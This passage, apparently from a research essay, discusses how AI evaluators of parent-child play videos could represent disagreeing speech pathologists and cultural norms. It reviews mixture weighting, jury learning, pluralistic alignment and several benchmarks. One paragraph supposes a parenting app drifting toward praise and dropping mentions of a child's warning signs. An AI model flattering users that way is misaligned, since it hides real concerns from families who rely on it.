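| Average | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distributional | A third for each grade | A third for each grade |
| Framework-specific | Gaze: Strong. Intention: Poor. All cues: Moderate | Gaze: Poor. Intention: Strong. All cues: Moderate |
| Observation-only | Describes the glances and the reach | Describes the talk and the play |

The majority, average and distributional targets are the same for these two clips, although the children did almost opposite things. The average is also the same for the Lego segment that all three pathologists called Moderate.

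The framework-specific target preserves the most information about the experts, but someone has to read three verdicts and decide what to do about them. The observation-only target avoids grading, but it isn't neutral, because someone chose what to describe. Shi and Choo prompt the model to write "None" when a person makes no sound, so the record shows every silence as a gap.

### Who sets the weights

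A distributional target can give some experts more influence than others. The usual formula is a *mixture*:

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y | x)

Here x is the clip, y is a possible grade, such as Poor, and Σₖ means a sum over all the frameworks, numbered by k. The term pₖ(y | x) is the probability that somebody using framework k would give clip x the grade y. The weight wₖ is how much framework k counts, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The evaluator assigns probability p(y | x) to grade y.

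Suppose each of the three pathologists is certain of a different grade for the Video 21 segment. With equal weights, each grade gets a third. If the gaze framework counts twice as much as each of the others, Strong gets a half and the other two grades get a quarter each. If one framework gets all the weight, the formula returns that framework's grade.

Three pathologists who each found the clip impossible to judge and graded it at random would also produce a probability of one third for each grade. A longer clip might help them, but it might do little for three who are each sure of a different answer. A developer therefore needs to keep each pathologist's probabilities as well as their sum. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should act.

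Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately. If seven of the ten experts a developer recruits rely on gaze, averaging their ratings gives that framework a weight of 0.7. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice, since it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. They recommend asking experts to state their framework before they start rating. For a tool with one known use, such as a crisis hotline, they would give more weight to the experts whose approach suits it. They think this wouldn't work for a general chatbot, because its developer can't predict who will use it next. A parenting app has a milder version of this problem, because it may serve both the parents of a late talker and a family that is just curious.

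When experts disagree about facts, researchers could decide how much weight to give each expert's grades by following children and checking whose grades best predicted their outcomes. Accuracy can't determine the weights if the disagreement is about what matters, and parents should have more say in that choice than the developer.

Majority voting gives a minority framework much less influence than a mixture does. If one expert in three holds it, that expert can affect the result only when the other two disagree. A bigger panel doesn't help. Suppose a third of all pathologists would call a clip fine, the rest would call it a problem, and a developer picks a panel at random. The minority view would win about 26% of the time on a panel of three, but only about 14% of the time on a panel of nine. A mixture with equal weights would give it a third of the weight on average, whatever the size of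 the panel.

### Where the methods come from

Researchers developed much of this by studying how people label offensive posts. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. Their model shared most of its layers across annotators but had a separate output for each. It predicted how all 18 would label a post, then combined the predictions by vote.

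This predicted the actual majority label slightly better than training on majority labels did. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 100 for a perfect model, rose from 57.3 to 59.5. On six emotion-labelling tasks, neither method was consistently better. Keeping the annotators separate therefore didn't reduce accuracy much, and it also helped identify when the model was likely to be wrong. The variance among the predicted labels, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got it right. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using this kind of signal to decide when to withhold a prediction or send the case to a person.

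The method needs many labels from each annotator. The hate-speech annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, while each pathologist labelled only 638 segments.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of weights explicit. Its system predicts how each annotator would rate a comment. A user decides what kinds of people should sit on the jury, and the system draws 100 juries of that composition and reports the median jury's verdict. Moderators of online communities composed 16 juries, whose verdicts on whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's in an average of 13.6% of cases. Most of these differences were on comments that annotators disagreed about more than usual.

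Gordon and colleagues object to reporting only a distribution, because someone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A similar feature in a parenting app could show that a low grade depended on a single expert's approach. But a user can pick a jury to get the verdict they want, and a company can blame the jury for its own decisions. Gordon and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish who is on their juries, and say the organisations remain responsible for the results.

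*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be *pluralistic*, meaning that it represents diverse values and perspectives.

Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer with the same probability as a chosen population would. If an evaluator worked this way and showed only one grade at a time, a parent who submitted the Video 21 segment repeatedly would get Strong, Moderate and Poor about equally often. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control. An evaluator could avoid it by showing what share of the population would give each grade. Somebody still has to choose the population, and a harmful opinion gets more weight if it is common.

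Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, as a framework-specific evaluator would. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and defining them too broadly can stereotype the people they are meant to represent. Prompts that name a culture carry the same risk.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time. For the Video 21 segment, the model might explain that the child coordinated gaze well but gave little sign of wanting to communicate, and that pathologists differ on which matters more. This is probably the most informative answer a parent could get in a few lines. However, the model can create false balance if it presents a fringe opinion as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen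 and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single small model can learn to answer this way, whereas an earlier system combined several models.

### Tests on expert labels

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, tested whether models reproduce the spread of expert opinion. Panels of five emergency physicians judged how urgently people needed care, based on the symptoms they described. The four-level scale ran from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The physicians split substantially on 217 cases. Linzmayer and colleagues then asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to judge each of those cases five times.

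No model closely matched the physicians. The models' answers clustered more tightly, and their distributions were typically between 0.8 and 1 level of urgency away from the physicians'. Stronger models have appeared since, and the test was also somewhat unfair. With only five answers on each side, even a model that shared the physicians' uncertainty exactly would often look different by chance. The models also weren't asked to estimate how other people would answer, which takes a different skill from varying one's own answer.

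When Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician on each panel with GPT-5-mini, the panel's agreement (alpha) rose from 0.04 to about 0.14. A developer who valued agreement for its own sake would prefer the model to the physician.

The models may be better at explaining a disagreement than at settling it. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the main source of disagreement and choose a label. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most divided cases rated the model's account of the uncertainty at 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its label in only 10 cases and with the panel's median in only six. One reviewer and 20 cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that explaining why experts differ could be more useful than adding another label.

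A model can also get the amount of disagreement right but predict the wrong majority answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that if 20% of people would answer yes and a model predicts 80%, the variance is the same (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) even though the majority is reversed. Tests of a distributional evaluator should therefore compare its whole predicted distribution with the human one, not just check how uncertain it seems.

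Imitating individual experts has so far been difficult. Lin and colleagues tried four ways of getting a small model to reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. The best method for each expert matched between 23% and 46% of that expert's scores exactly. The experts often didn't repeat their own scores either, which makes these results less discouraging.

A developer could instead group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this worked better than either majority labels or one model per annotator on several subjective language tasks. Grouping gives the model more examples to learn from, which would help with so few clinical labels. But three pathologists are too few to group. Pairing the two who agreed most would isolate the one who looks for intention, much as majority voting does.

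Matching a framework's verdicts also doesn't show that a model is using that framework. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process followed an organisation's policy. An evaluator might match the gaze-focused pathologist on most clips by noticing which children talk, but fail on a quiet child. A developer could test for this with pairs of clips that differ only in where the child looks.

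Experts can sometimes agree on a standard. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians practised scoring conversations with health chatbots over three rounds, discussing their disagreements and receiving guides and examples. They first scored too generously and then overcorrected, but by the final round only two major disagreements remained. This is good evidence that training can remove confusion about a scale, and a developer should probably try such training before building a separate model for each framework. But, as with any trained panel, the clinicians' agreement doesn't show that they settled on the right standard.

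### Views that nobody on the panel holds

An expert-only target can't represent a view that is absent from the panel. In the mixture formula, if pₖ(Strong | x) is zero for every framework k, then p(Strong | x) is zero too, whatever the weights.

All three pathologists graded the silent child in Video 9 Poor, and they may have been wrong. The majority label, the average and all three frameworks give the same grade, and the distribution is 100% Poor. If the grade is wrong, none of these targets would reveal the error, and there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. The observation-only target is the only one that leaves the grade open.

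The pathologist from Tanna might rate the clip Strong if, for example, the child were leaning against the parent's knee. If that rating had a quarter of the weight, the probability of Strong would rise from zero to 0.25, though Strong would still lose a majority vote by three to one.

The missing view may be one that no pathologist holds. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers, peer support specialists and community health workers may have their own frameworks, and expect that including them would make disagreement more complicated. A grandmother on Tanna, for example, probably knows better than a visiting clinician what a touch means there, but she may not know whether a child's speech is delayed. It would make sense to ask local caregivers what a behaviour means and to rely on follow-up studies for whether it predicts a difficulty.

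If a language model plays the missing experts, the simulated panel may mostly reflect the opinions of that one model. In a preliminary analysis for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), agreement between labels depended more on which model produced them than on which expert persona the model had adopted.

### Letting experts set limits and families adapt

In *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo divide decisions between experts and families, an approach they call *layered community alignment*. In the expert layer, a model describes and grades an interaction in terms that pathologists recognise. In the translation layer, pathologists decide what parents should see and how to word it. In the family layer, parents adapt the feedback to their own circumstances, within limits the pathologists set.

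Shi and Choo worked with five families, each with a child under three, who filmed themselves at home. Three pathologists reviewed the model's analyses. They wanted the parents' version to use a softer tone, leave out labels such as "Poor", and turn therapy goals into suggestions for everyday play. Shi and Choo then built that version for the families to try. Parents found some of the feedback accurate but "textbook-like". They wanted it to reflect their child's temperament, stage of development and mood, and the family's routines.

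The feedback sounded like a textbook partly because, before writing, the system looked up relevant passages in texts on coaching parents, including *It Takes Two to Talk*, *More Than Words* and *The Floortime Manual*. All three pathologists from the earlier study had trained in the programmes these texts belong to. Looking up passages gives the model a definite source for its advice, which is better than relying on whatever it absorbed in training. But it also means that the limits and the advice can both come from one professional tradition.

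The quiet father with the train track would no longer see the grade "Poor". He might see a friendly suggestion to name the pieces as his daughter picks them up, which still implies that his silence is something to fix. He could ask for a version that suits her mood or their evenings together, but the goal would still be for him to talk more. The five families in the study didn't ask to change the goals, but they had volunteered to share videos with pathologists, so they probably don't include the families who would object most.

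Shi and Choo raise several objections themselves. It may be paternalistic for pathologists to withhold something that parents would want to know, and heavy softening could hide a real concern and delay help. They want the filtering rules to be visible and open to challenge. For instance, an app could tell parents that it withholds grades and let them ask a pathologist for an explanation.

Another worry is that feedback tailored to each family's preferences will drift away from clinical standards. If parents reward the app for praising them, it may stop mentioning that a child doesn't respond to her name. But drift is a problem only where the standard suits the child and family. For a healthy child in a quiet family, moving away from a rule about frequent talk might improve the feedback. Parents' satisfaction can't show whether the drift helped or harmed, so somebody would have to check how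 the children develop.

Shi and Choo say the study was meant to explore these tensions, not to validate the system, and it did not compare cultures. They describe it as an open challenge to extend the experts' limits across different families and cultures. The approach also doesn't resolve disagreement among the experts who set the limits. For example, pathologists can agree to hide the word "Poor" but disagree about which children it describes.

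### Which target suits which use

Supporting a clinician is the easiest case. Timestamped observations without verdicts would save some note-taking, and the clinician can replay the video, correct mistakes and supply the history. If the system also gives verdicts, it should base each one on a specific framework. Shi and Choo suggest adapting such tools to each clinician's own judgement, which they expect to be fairly stable. But a gaze-focused clinician who receives only gaze-focused verdicts may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation. It would be more useful to show how a colleague with another framework might grade the same clip, especially when the two would disagree.

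For parents, Shi and Choo suggest a consensus drawn from a much larger and more varied group of experts. Consensus is reasonable for advice that experts agree on and good evidence supports, such as getting a child's hearing checked if she doesn't react to sounds. It is a poor basis for grading play, because majority voting can erase a minority framework. Showing parents three conflicting grades would confuse them, so it seems better to describe what the child did and offer suggestions for goals the parents have chosen. The layered approach could do this if families could change the goals as well as the wording. It would also need an expert-tested rule for when to recommend an assessment, so that a gentle tone doesn't hide a serious concern.

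Screening is harder because it has to end in a decision about whether to refer the child. The best target is how children turn out, or a full assessment by clinicians who know the community. Until such data exist, a distribution of expert opinion is more useful than a majority label, because it lets a service decide how much concern is enough. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to refer a child whenever the probability of a difficulty is above 1 in 5, but if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 in 2. The share of experts who are worried isn't the same as that probability, so a service would first have to find out how often children have a difficulty when, say, a third of the experts are worried.

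Jafari and colleagues recommend sending a case to a person when there is disagreement. This is sensible for screening too, although it might lead to more referrals for families who communicate in unfamiliar ways. Those referrals would do little harm if they led to a conversation with someone who asks about the family, but much more if they led to a year on a waiting list. The rule also wouldn't flag cases like Video 9, where the experts agree. A service would also have to send some unanimous cases for independent review, preferably by people from the family's own community.

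A screening evaluator also needs the option of giving no verdict. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of language models in psychiatry, treats asking for more information and declining to diagnose as answers that can be correct. The two psychiatrists who labelled the cases disagreed mostly about whether the notes contained enough information, and a third psychiatrist settled those disagreements. A developer should therefore record experts' disagreements about when to withhold a judgement, as well as their disagreements about grades.

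## Telling the evaluator which culture it is judging

If a standard suits some families and not others, one remedy is to tell the evaluator where each family is from. A developer could add to the prompt, "This family is from Nigeria. Judge the interaction by local norms." This is easy and needs no new training data, but it assumes that the model knows the local norms and that this particular family follows them.

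"Local norms" is also ambiguous, because a norm can describe what people do or prescribe what they ought to do (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural Compass*). If adults in a village seldom talk to infants, they may disapprove of doing so or just be busy. An evaluator that took the local average as its standard could mark a mother down for chatting to her baby, even if none of her neighbours minded. Neither kind of norm shows whether a practice is good for the child.

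### How far judgements differ between countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested evaluators that receive cultural context, although they studied the behaviour of AI systems, not caregivers. They recruited 60 lay people, five for each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 short scenes and judged whether the AI in them showed a particular fault fully, partly or not at all. In one scene, a user suspects *usog*, a Filipino folk belief that a visitor can bring on illness. The AI names medical causes first but helps the user keep a log of the visit and the symptoms. The raters decided whether that help validated the belief.

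The scenes covered 11 such questions and produced 1,860 labels. Only one question had the same majority answer in every country, and four had opposed answers. The paper also reports that eight questions received all three possible answers. Each of those eight must have received a yes in one country and a no in another, so it is unclear why only four count as opposed.

Some of this variation is probably noise. Agreement between raters from the same country averaged only 0.28 on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose people everywhere held the same view on a question, but each country's small panel had an 80% chance of reflecting it. All 12 panels would then agree only about 7% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times). So the fact that they agreed on only one of 11 questions is weak evidence that cultures differ.

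The opposed answers are better evidence, but raters in different countries judged different versions of each scene. A model had rewritten each scene to suit the country, which produced 372 scenes. Raters in two countries might disagree because one group saw a more blatant case. The study was also entirely in English.

Ayad and colleagues then compared four models' judgements with the majority judgement in each country. The models matched people best in the countries where people agreed with each other. Agreement among the raters was 0.54 for Nigeria but only 0.10 for France, so there may be no shared French view for a model to learn. The models' judgements also varied less from country to country than people's did. Panels of five would vary somewhat by chance, which may explain part of the difference.

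### What models know about everyday norms

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a much larger human benchmark. In an earlier survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate it is to do 15 everyday things, such as talking, reading a newspaper or kissing, in each of ten situations. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

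The models' estimates differed far too little between societies, with a spread only 43% to 49% as large as the survey's. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. If the ratings follow bell curves, a model with these correlations would pick the more accepting of two societies about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

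The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ in these. They did badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking, which is discouraging if an evaluator has to judge how much talk is normal in a particular place. However, the survey didn't cover talking to infants.

This undercuts the instruction to judge by local norms, because a model can't adjust for a difference it has no information about. In the earlier example of two invented communities, the shared cut-off flagged 39% of community B's children instead of 10%. An evaluator that adjusted for only half of the difference between the communities would still flag about 22%. If it adjusted by the same amount in the wrong direction, it would flag about 59%, which is worse than not adjusting.

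Prompting the models in the language of the survey helped modestly, but they still underestimated the differences. None of the four reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Leaving the society out of the prompt doesn't make an evaluator neutral, because the models' ratings were then closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States.

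The survey is also limited because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. Eriksson and colleagues tried asking GPT-5 specifically about students, but this barely helped. They can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to check this for caregiving before relying on it.

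### Local rules with fixed limits

Developers can write the local rules themselves instead of depending on what a model knows. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) did this for KIDBench, a benchmark that tests how chatbots answer children aged 7 to 11. An AI judge scores each answer on five general qualities, including safety and emotional support. For children in China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, it also scores cultural fit, using a list of rules for that country. The researchers drew the rules from public sources and checked that none overrode the protections meant for every child.

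Under one rule for China, the judge should not pathologize endurance, or "eating bitterness", but should "hold a hard safety line" for self-harm, abuse or danger. Under a rule for Nigeria, the judge marks a chatbot down for telling a child to look an elder in the eye. A similar rule could stop a parenting app from counting lowered eyes against a child who is playing with her grandfather.

Local rules can also make an evaluator stricter. The Nigerian list treats accusing a child of witchcraft as a child-protection emergency, which a checklist written in Chicago might not mention. A local rule for a caregiving evaluator might likewise name a danger that outsiders wouldn't recognise.

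Someone still has to decide what the fixed limits are. Under the Nigerian rules, the judge must distinguish discipline from injury when a child mentions being caned. This seems to permit punishment that hurts but doesn't injure, even though hitting failed the test for legitimacy. But the rules cover what a chatbot should tell a child, and a child may be safer if advised to find a sympathetic relative than to confront the family. An evaluator that judged the parents would need a different rule.

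It is also hard to check whether the rules are right. Arif and colleagues trained a model partly on answers that followed the rules, then had three people from each country compare its answers with another model's. People preferred the trained model in all four countries, but they had the same cultural guidelines in front of them, so their preference doesn't independently support the rules. The trained model had also learned general child safety, which could explain why people preferred it.

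The three Nigerian annotators agreed on only a third of their comparisons, barely more than expected by chance given how often each annotator chose each answer. Yet every model tested got its highest cultural-fit score for Nigeria. A model's answers can apparently fit a written description of a culture even when people from that culture disagree about which answers suit it. Arif and colleagues cite *Whose Norms?* (2026) for similarly substantial disagreement within cultures.

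### Advice for families who depend on one another

An evaluator could also misjudge families in which relatives make decisions together or expect a lot of each other. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) describes this problem in AI advice for people caring for a relative, such as a daughter whose mother has dementia. It lists "pathologizing collectivist family structures" as a failure and gives "you need to set boundaries" as an example.

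Madad works for a company that makes AI for such caregivers, and gives no figure for how often models respond this way. Setting boundaries can also be good advice for an exhausted daughter. It becomes a mistake when the model treats living with her mother and putting her mother first as problems in themselves.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 invented people from six cultural backgrounds, including Afghan, Māori and Vietnamese. Each person kept some of their culture's norms, such as deferring to elders, and avoided others. Models answered 52 real health questions as if each of these people had asked them. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's answers fitted the person's preferences, depending on what it received besides the question.

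| Information GPT-5.2 received | Fitted norms the person kept | Fitted norms the person avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations with the person | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the norms the person kept or avoided | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2 did much better for people who avoided their culture's norms, but it did nearly as well for them when it knew nothing about them, probably because its ordinary advice already suited them. That advice seldom suited someone who wanted to consult an elder before deciding on treatment.

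These percentages may be too harsh, since a sensible answer about a rash can't accommodate all of a person's preferences. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and scored the answers, and its scores matched those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. Still, GPT-5.2 improved enough when given the list to suggest that knowing a person's own habits helps, though much less than one might hope.

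### A quiet Tseltal caregiver

Suppose an 18-month-old girl sits against her aunt's knee while the aunt sorts beans. The girl holds out a bean, and the aunt takes it and drops it in the basket. Neither speaks during the four-minute clip, and the evaluator grades it Poor. Then someone tells the evaluator that the family is Tseltal and lives in a village in the Mexican highlands.

The evaluator should now stop treating the aunt's silence as a sign that the girl will talk late, because Tseltal children seem to start talking on time even though adults address them for only a few minutes an hour. It should also allow for the other people who may talk to her during the day, and give weight to wordless exchanges such as the one with the bean.

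The evaluator should not expect less of the girl. An 18-month-old who has no words or doesn't react to loud noises needs a hearing check, whether she lives in Chiapas or Chicago. If she cried in pain and nobody came, that would be worrying in either place.

The evaluator also shouldn't expect Tseltal caregivers to be silent. In the most comparable recordings, Tseltal children heard about as much speech directed to them as North American children did. If the aunt is usually talkative but has hardly spoken since her husband died, an evaluator that attributed her silence to Tseltal culture would be wrong and would overlook her bereavement.

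The evaluator still lacks information about whether the girl chatters with her cousins, whether she hears well, whether the camera made her aunt shy, and whether the family wants help preparing her for a school that teaches in Spanish. The research on Tseltal children's language covers only a few dozen children, so it can't settle any of these questions for one girl.

Most of these corrections don't depend on the girl being Tseltal. They should also apply to the quiet father with the train track, but nobody is likely to enter a culture for him if he lives in Ohio. It would be better to change what the evaluator infers from anyone's silence than to make an exception when someone enters a particular culture.

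### Country, stereotypes and mixed families

Most of these studies use country to stand for culture, and several acknowledge that this is crude. If someone had told the evaluator only that the aunt was Mexican, it might have compared her with parents in Mexico City. Cheng and colleagues found that naming the country had little consistent effect on how often models broke its norms. The rate of breaking norms between people fell from 22% to 16% for one model, stayed at 15% for another, and rose from 4% to 7% for a third. All three models are now old, and an AI judge did the scoring.

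A different risk with more specific labels is that they may have little effect. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to read film plots from their own country and write down the social norms involved. GPT-4 did the same task, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from that country. The instruction did not significantly change how accurate or culturally specific GPT-4's norms were.

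GPT-4's norms looked less stereotyped than the norms people wrote. But when Liu and colleagues asked it to rate statements as a Chinese person would, it mostly disagreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", while Chinese raters moderately agreed. GPT-4 is old by now, but another problem may be harder to fix with a better model. People tended to rate norms as more stereotypical when they also rated them as more specific to a culture (a correlation of 0.46). Adding cultural detail to a prompt may therefore also add stereotypes, even if the detail is accurate on average.

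KIDBench's rules for Nigeria warn against assuming that all Nigerians share one religion, but then tell the judge to infer a child's likely religion and region from names such as Aisha or Chioma. This guess, made without asking the child, may often be right. When it is wrong, she gets an answer suited to somebody else's family.

A developer can look for stereotyping by giving an evaluator the same clip with several labels and with none. The label "Nigerian" may reasonably change how the evaluator interprets lowered eyes, but it shouldn't change whether the evaluator notices that a child is hurt. Ayad and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for political bias fell from 8.8 out of 10 with no country specified to 2.7 across the 12 countries. But they changed both the scenarios and the evaluator's context, so the result doesn't show how a label alone affects a grade.

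Migrants and mixed families don't fit any single label. If the girl's mother is Tseltal, her father is from Guadalajara and the family lives in Los Angeles, the evaluator could apply any of three sets of norms, and the parents may follow parts of each. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem because their annotators from China, India and Iran were living in English-speaking countries. Before the task, they showed the annotators images such as flags and festivals to bring the intended culture to mind. A family filming itself at breakfast gets no such preparation and may not have a single culture.

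Asking for ethnicity also has drawbacks. Some parents will wonder who else will see the answer, especially if they have reason to fear the authorities, and they may stop using the service. Others will suspect that their child will get a different standard of care. They could be right, since a service that explains every low score by culture will miss children who need help. A company that stores ethnicity alongside a grade for a child's behaviour also creates a record that could do harm if it leaked or an insurer bought it.

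### Asking the family instead

The alternative is to ask directly about the things ethnicity is used as a proxy for. An app could ask every family who talks with the child on an ordinary day, how she lets people know what she wants, and whether she does what her siblings or cousins did at her age. It could also ask whether anyone is worried about her and what, if anything, the family would like help with.

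These questions work as well for the father in Ohio as for the aunt in Chiapas. Nobody has to choose a category, so a family in Los Angeles can describe its own mixture of habits. The answers are also directly relevant to the grade, because the girl's silence beside the basket means very little if she names things for her cousins all day.

But families' accounts of themselves can be wrong. Parents may overestimate how much they talk, or give the answer they think a professional wants. A first-time parent may have no other child to compare with. Relatives may disagree about what they want for the girl, so it matters who fills in the form. Even sincere answers can't show whether a practice does harm.

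The evaluator also has to use what it is told. When GPT-5.2 received a list of a person's own norms, it accommodated fewer than a quarter of those the person kept. A developer could reduce this problem by linking particular answers to particular criteria. For instance, if the family reports that the girl's cousins do most of the talking with her, the app would stop estimating her exposure to language from a clip of her aunt. An answer about family customs should never cancel a fixed rule, such as the one for a child who doesn't react to sound.

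None of these studies tested this on videos of caregivers and children. Researchers could start by giving an evaluator the same clips under three conditions: with no context, with an ethnic label, and with the family's answers. They could then compare its grades with full assessments by clinicians who know the community. The sample would need to include some children who have difficulties, because otherwise an evaluator that accepted every explanation would appear to do very well.
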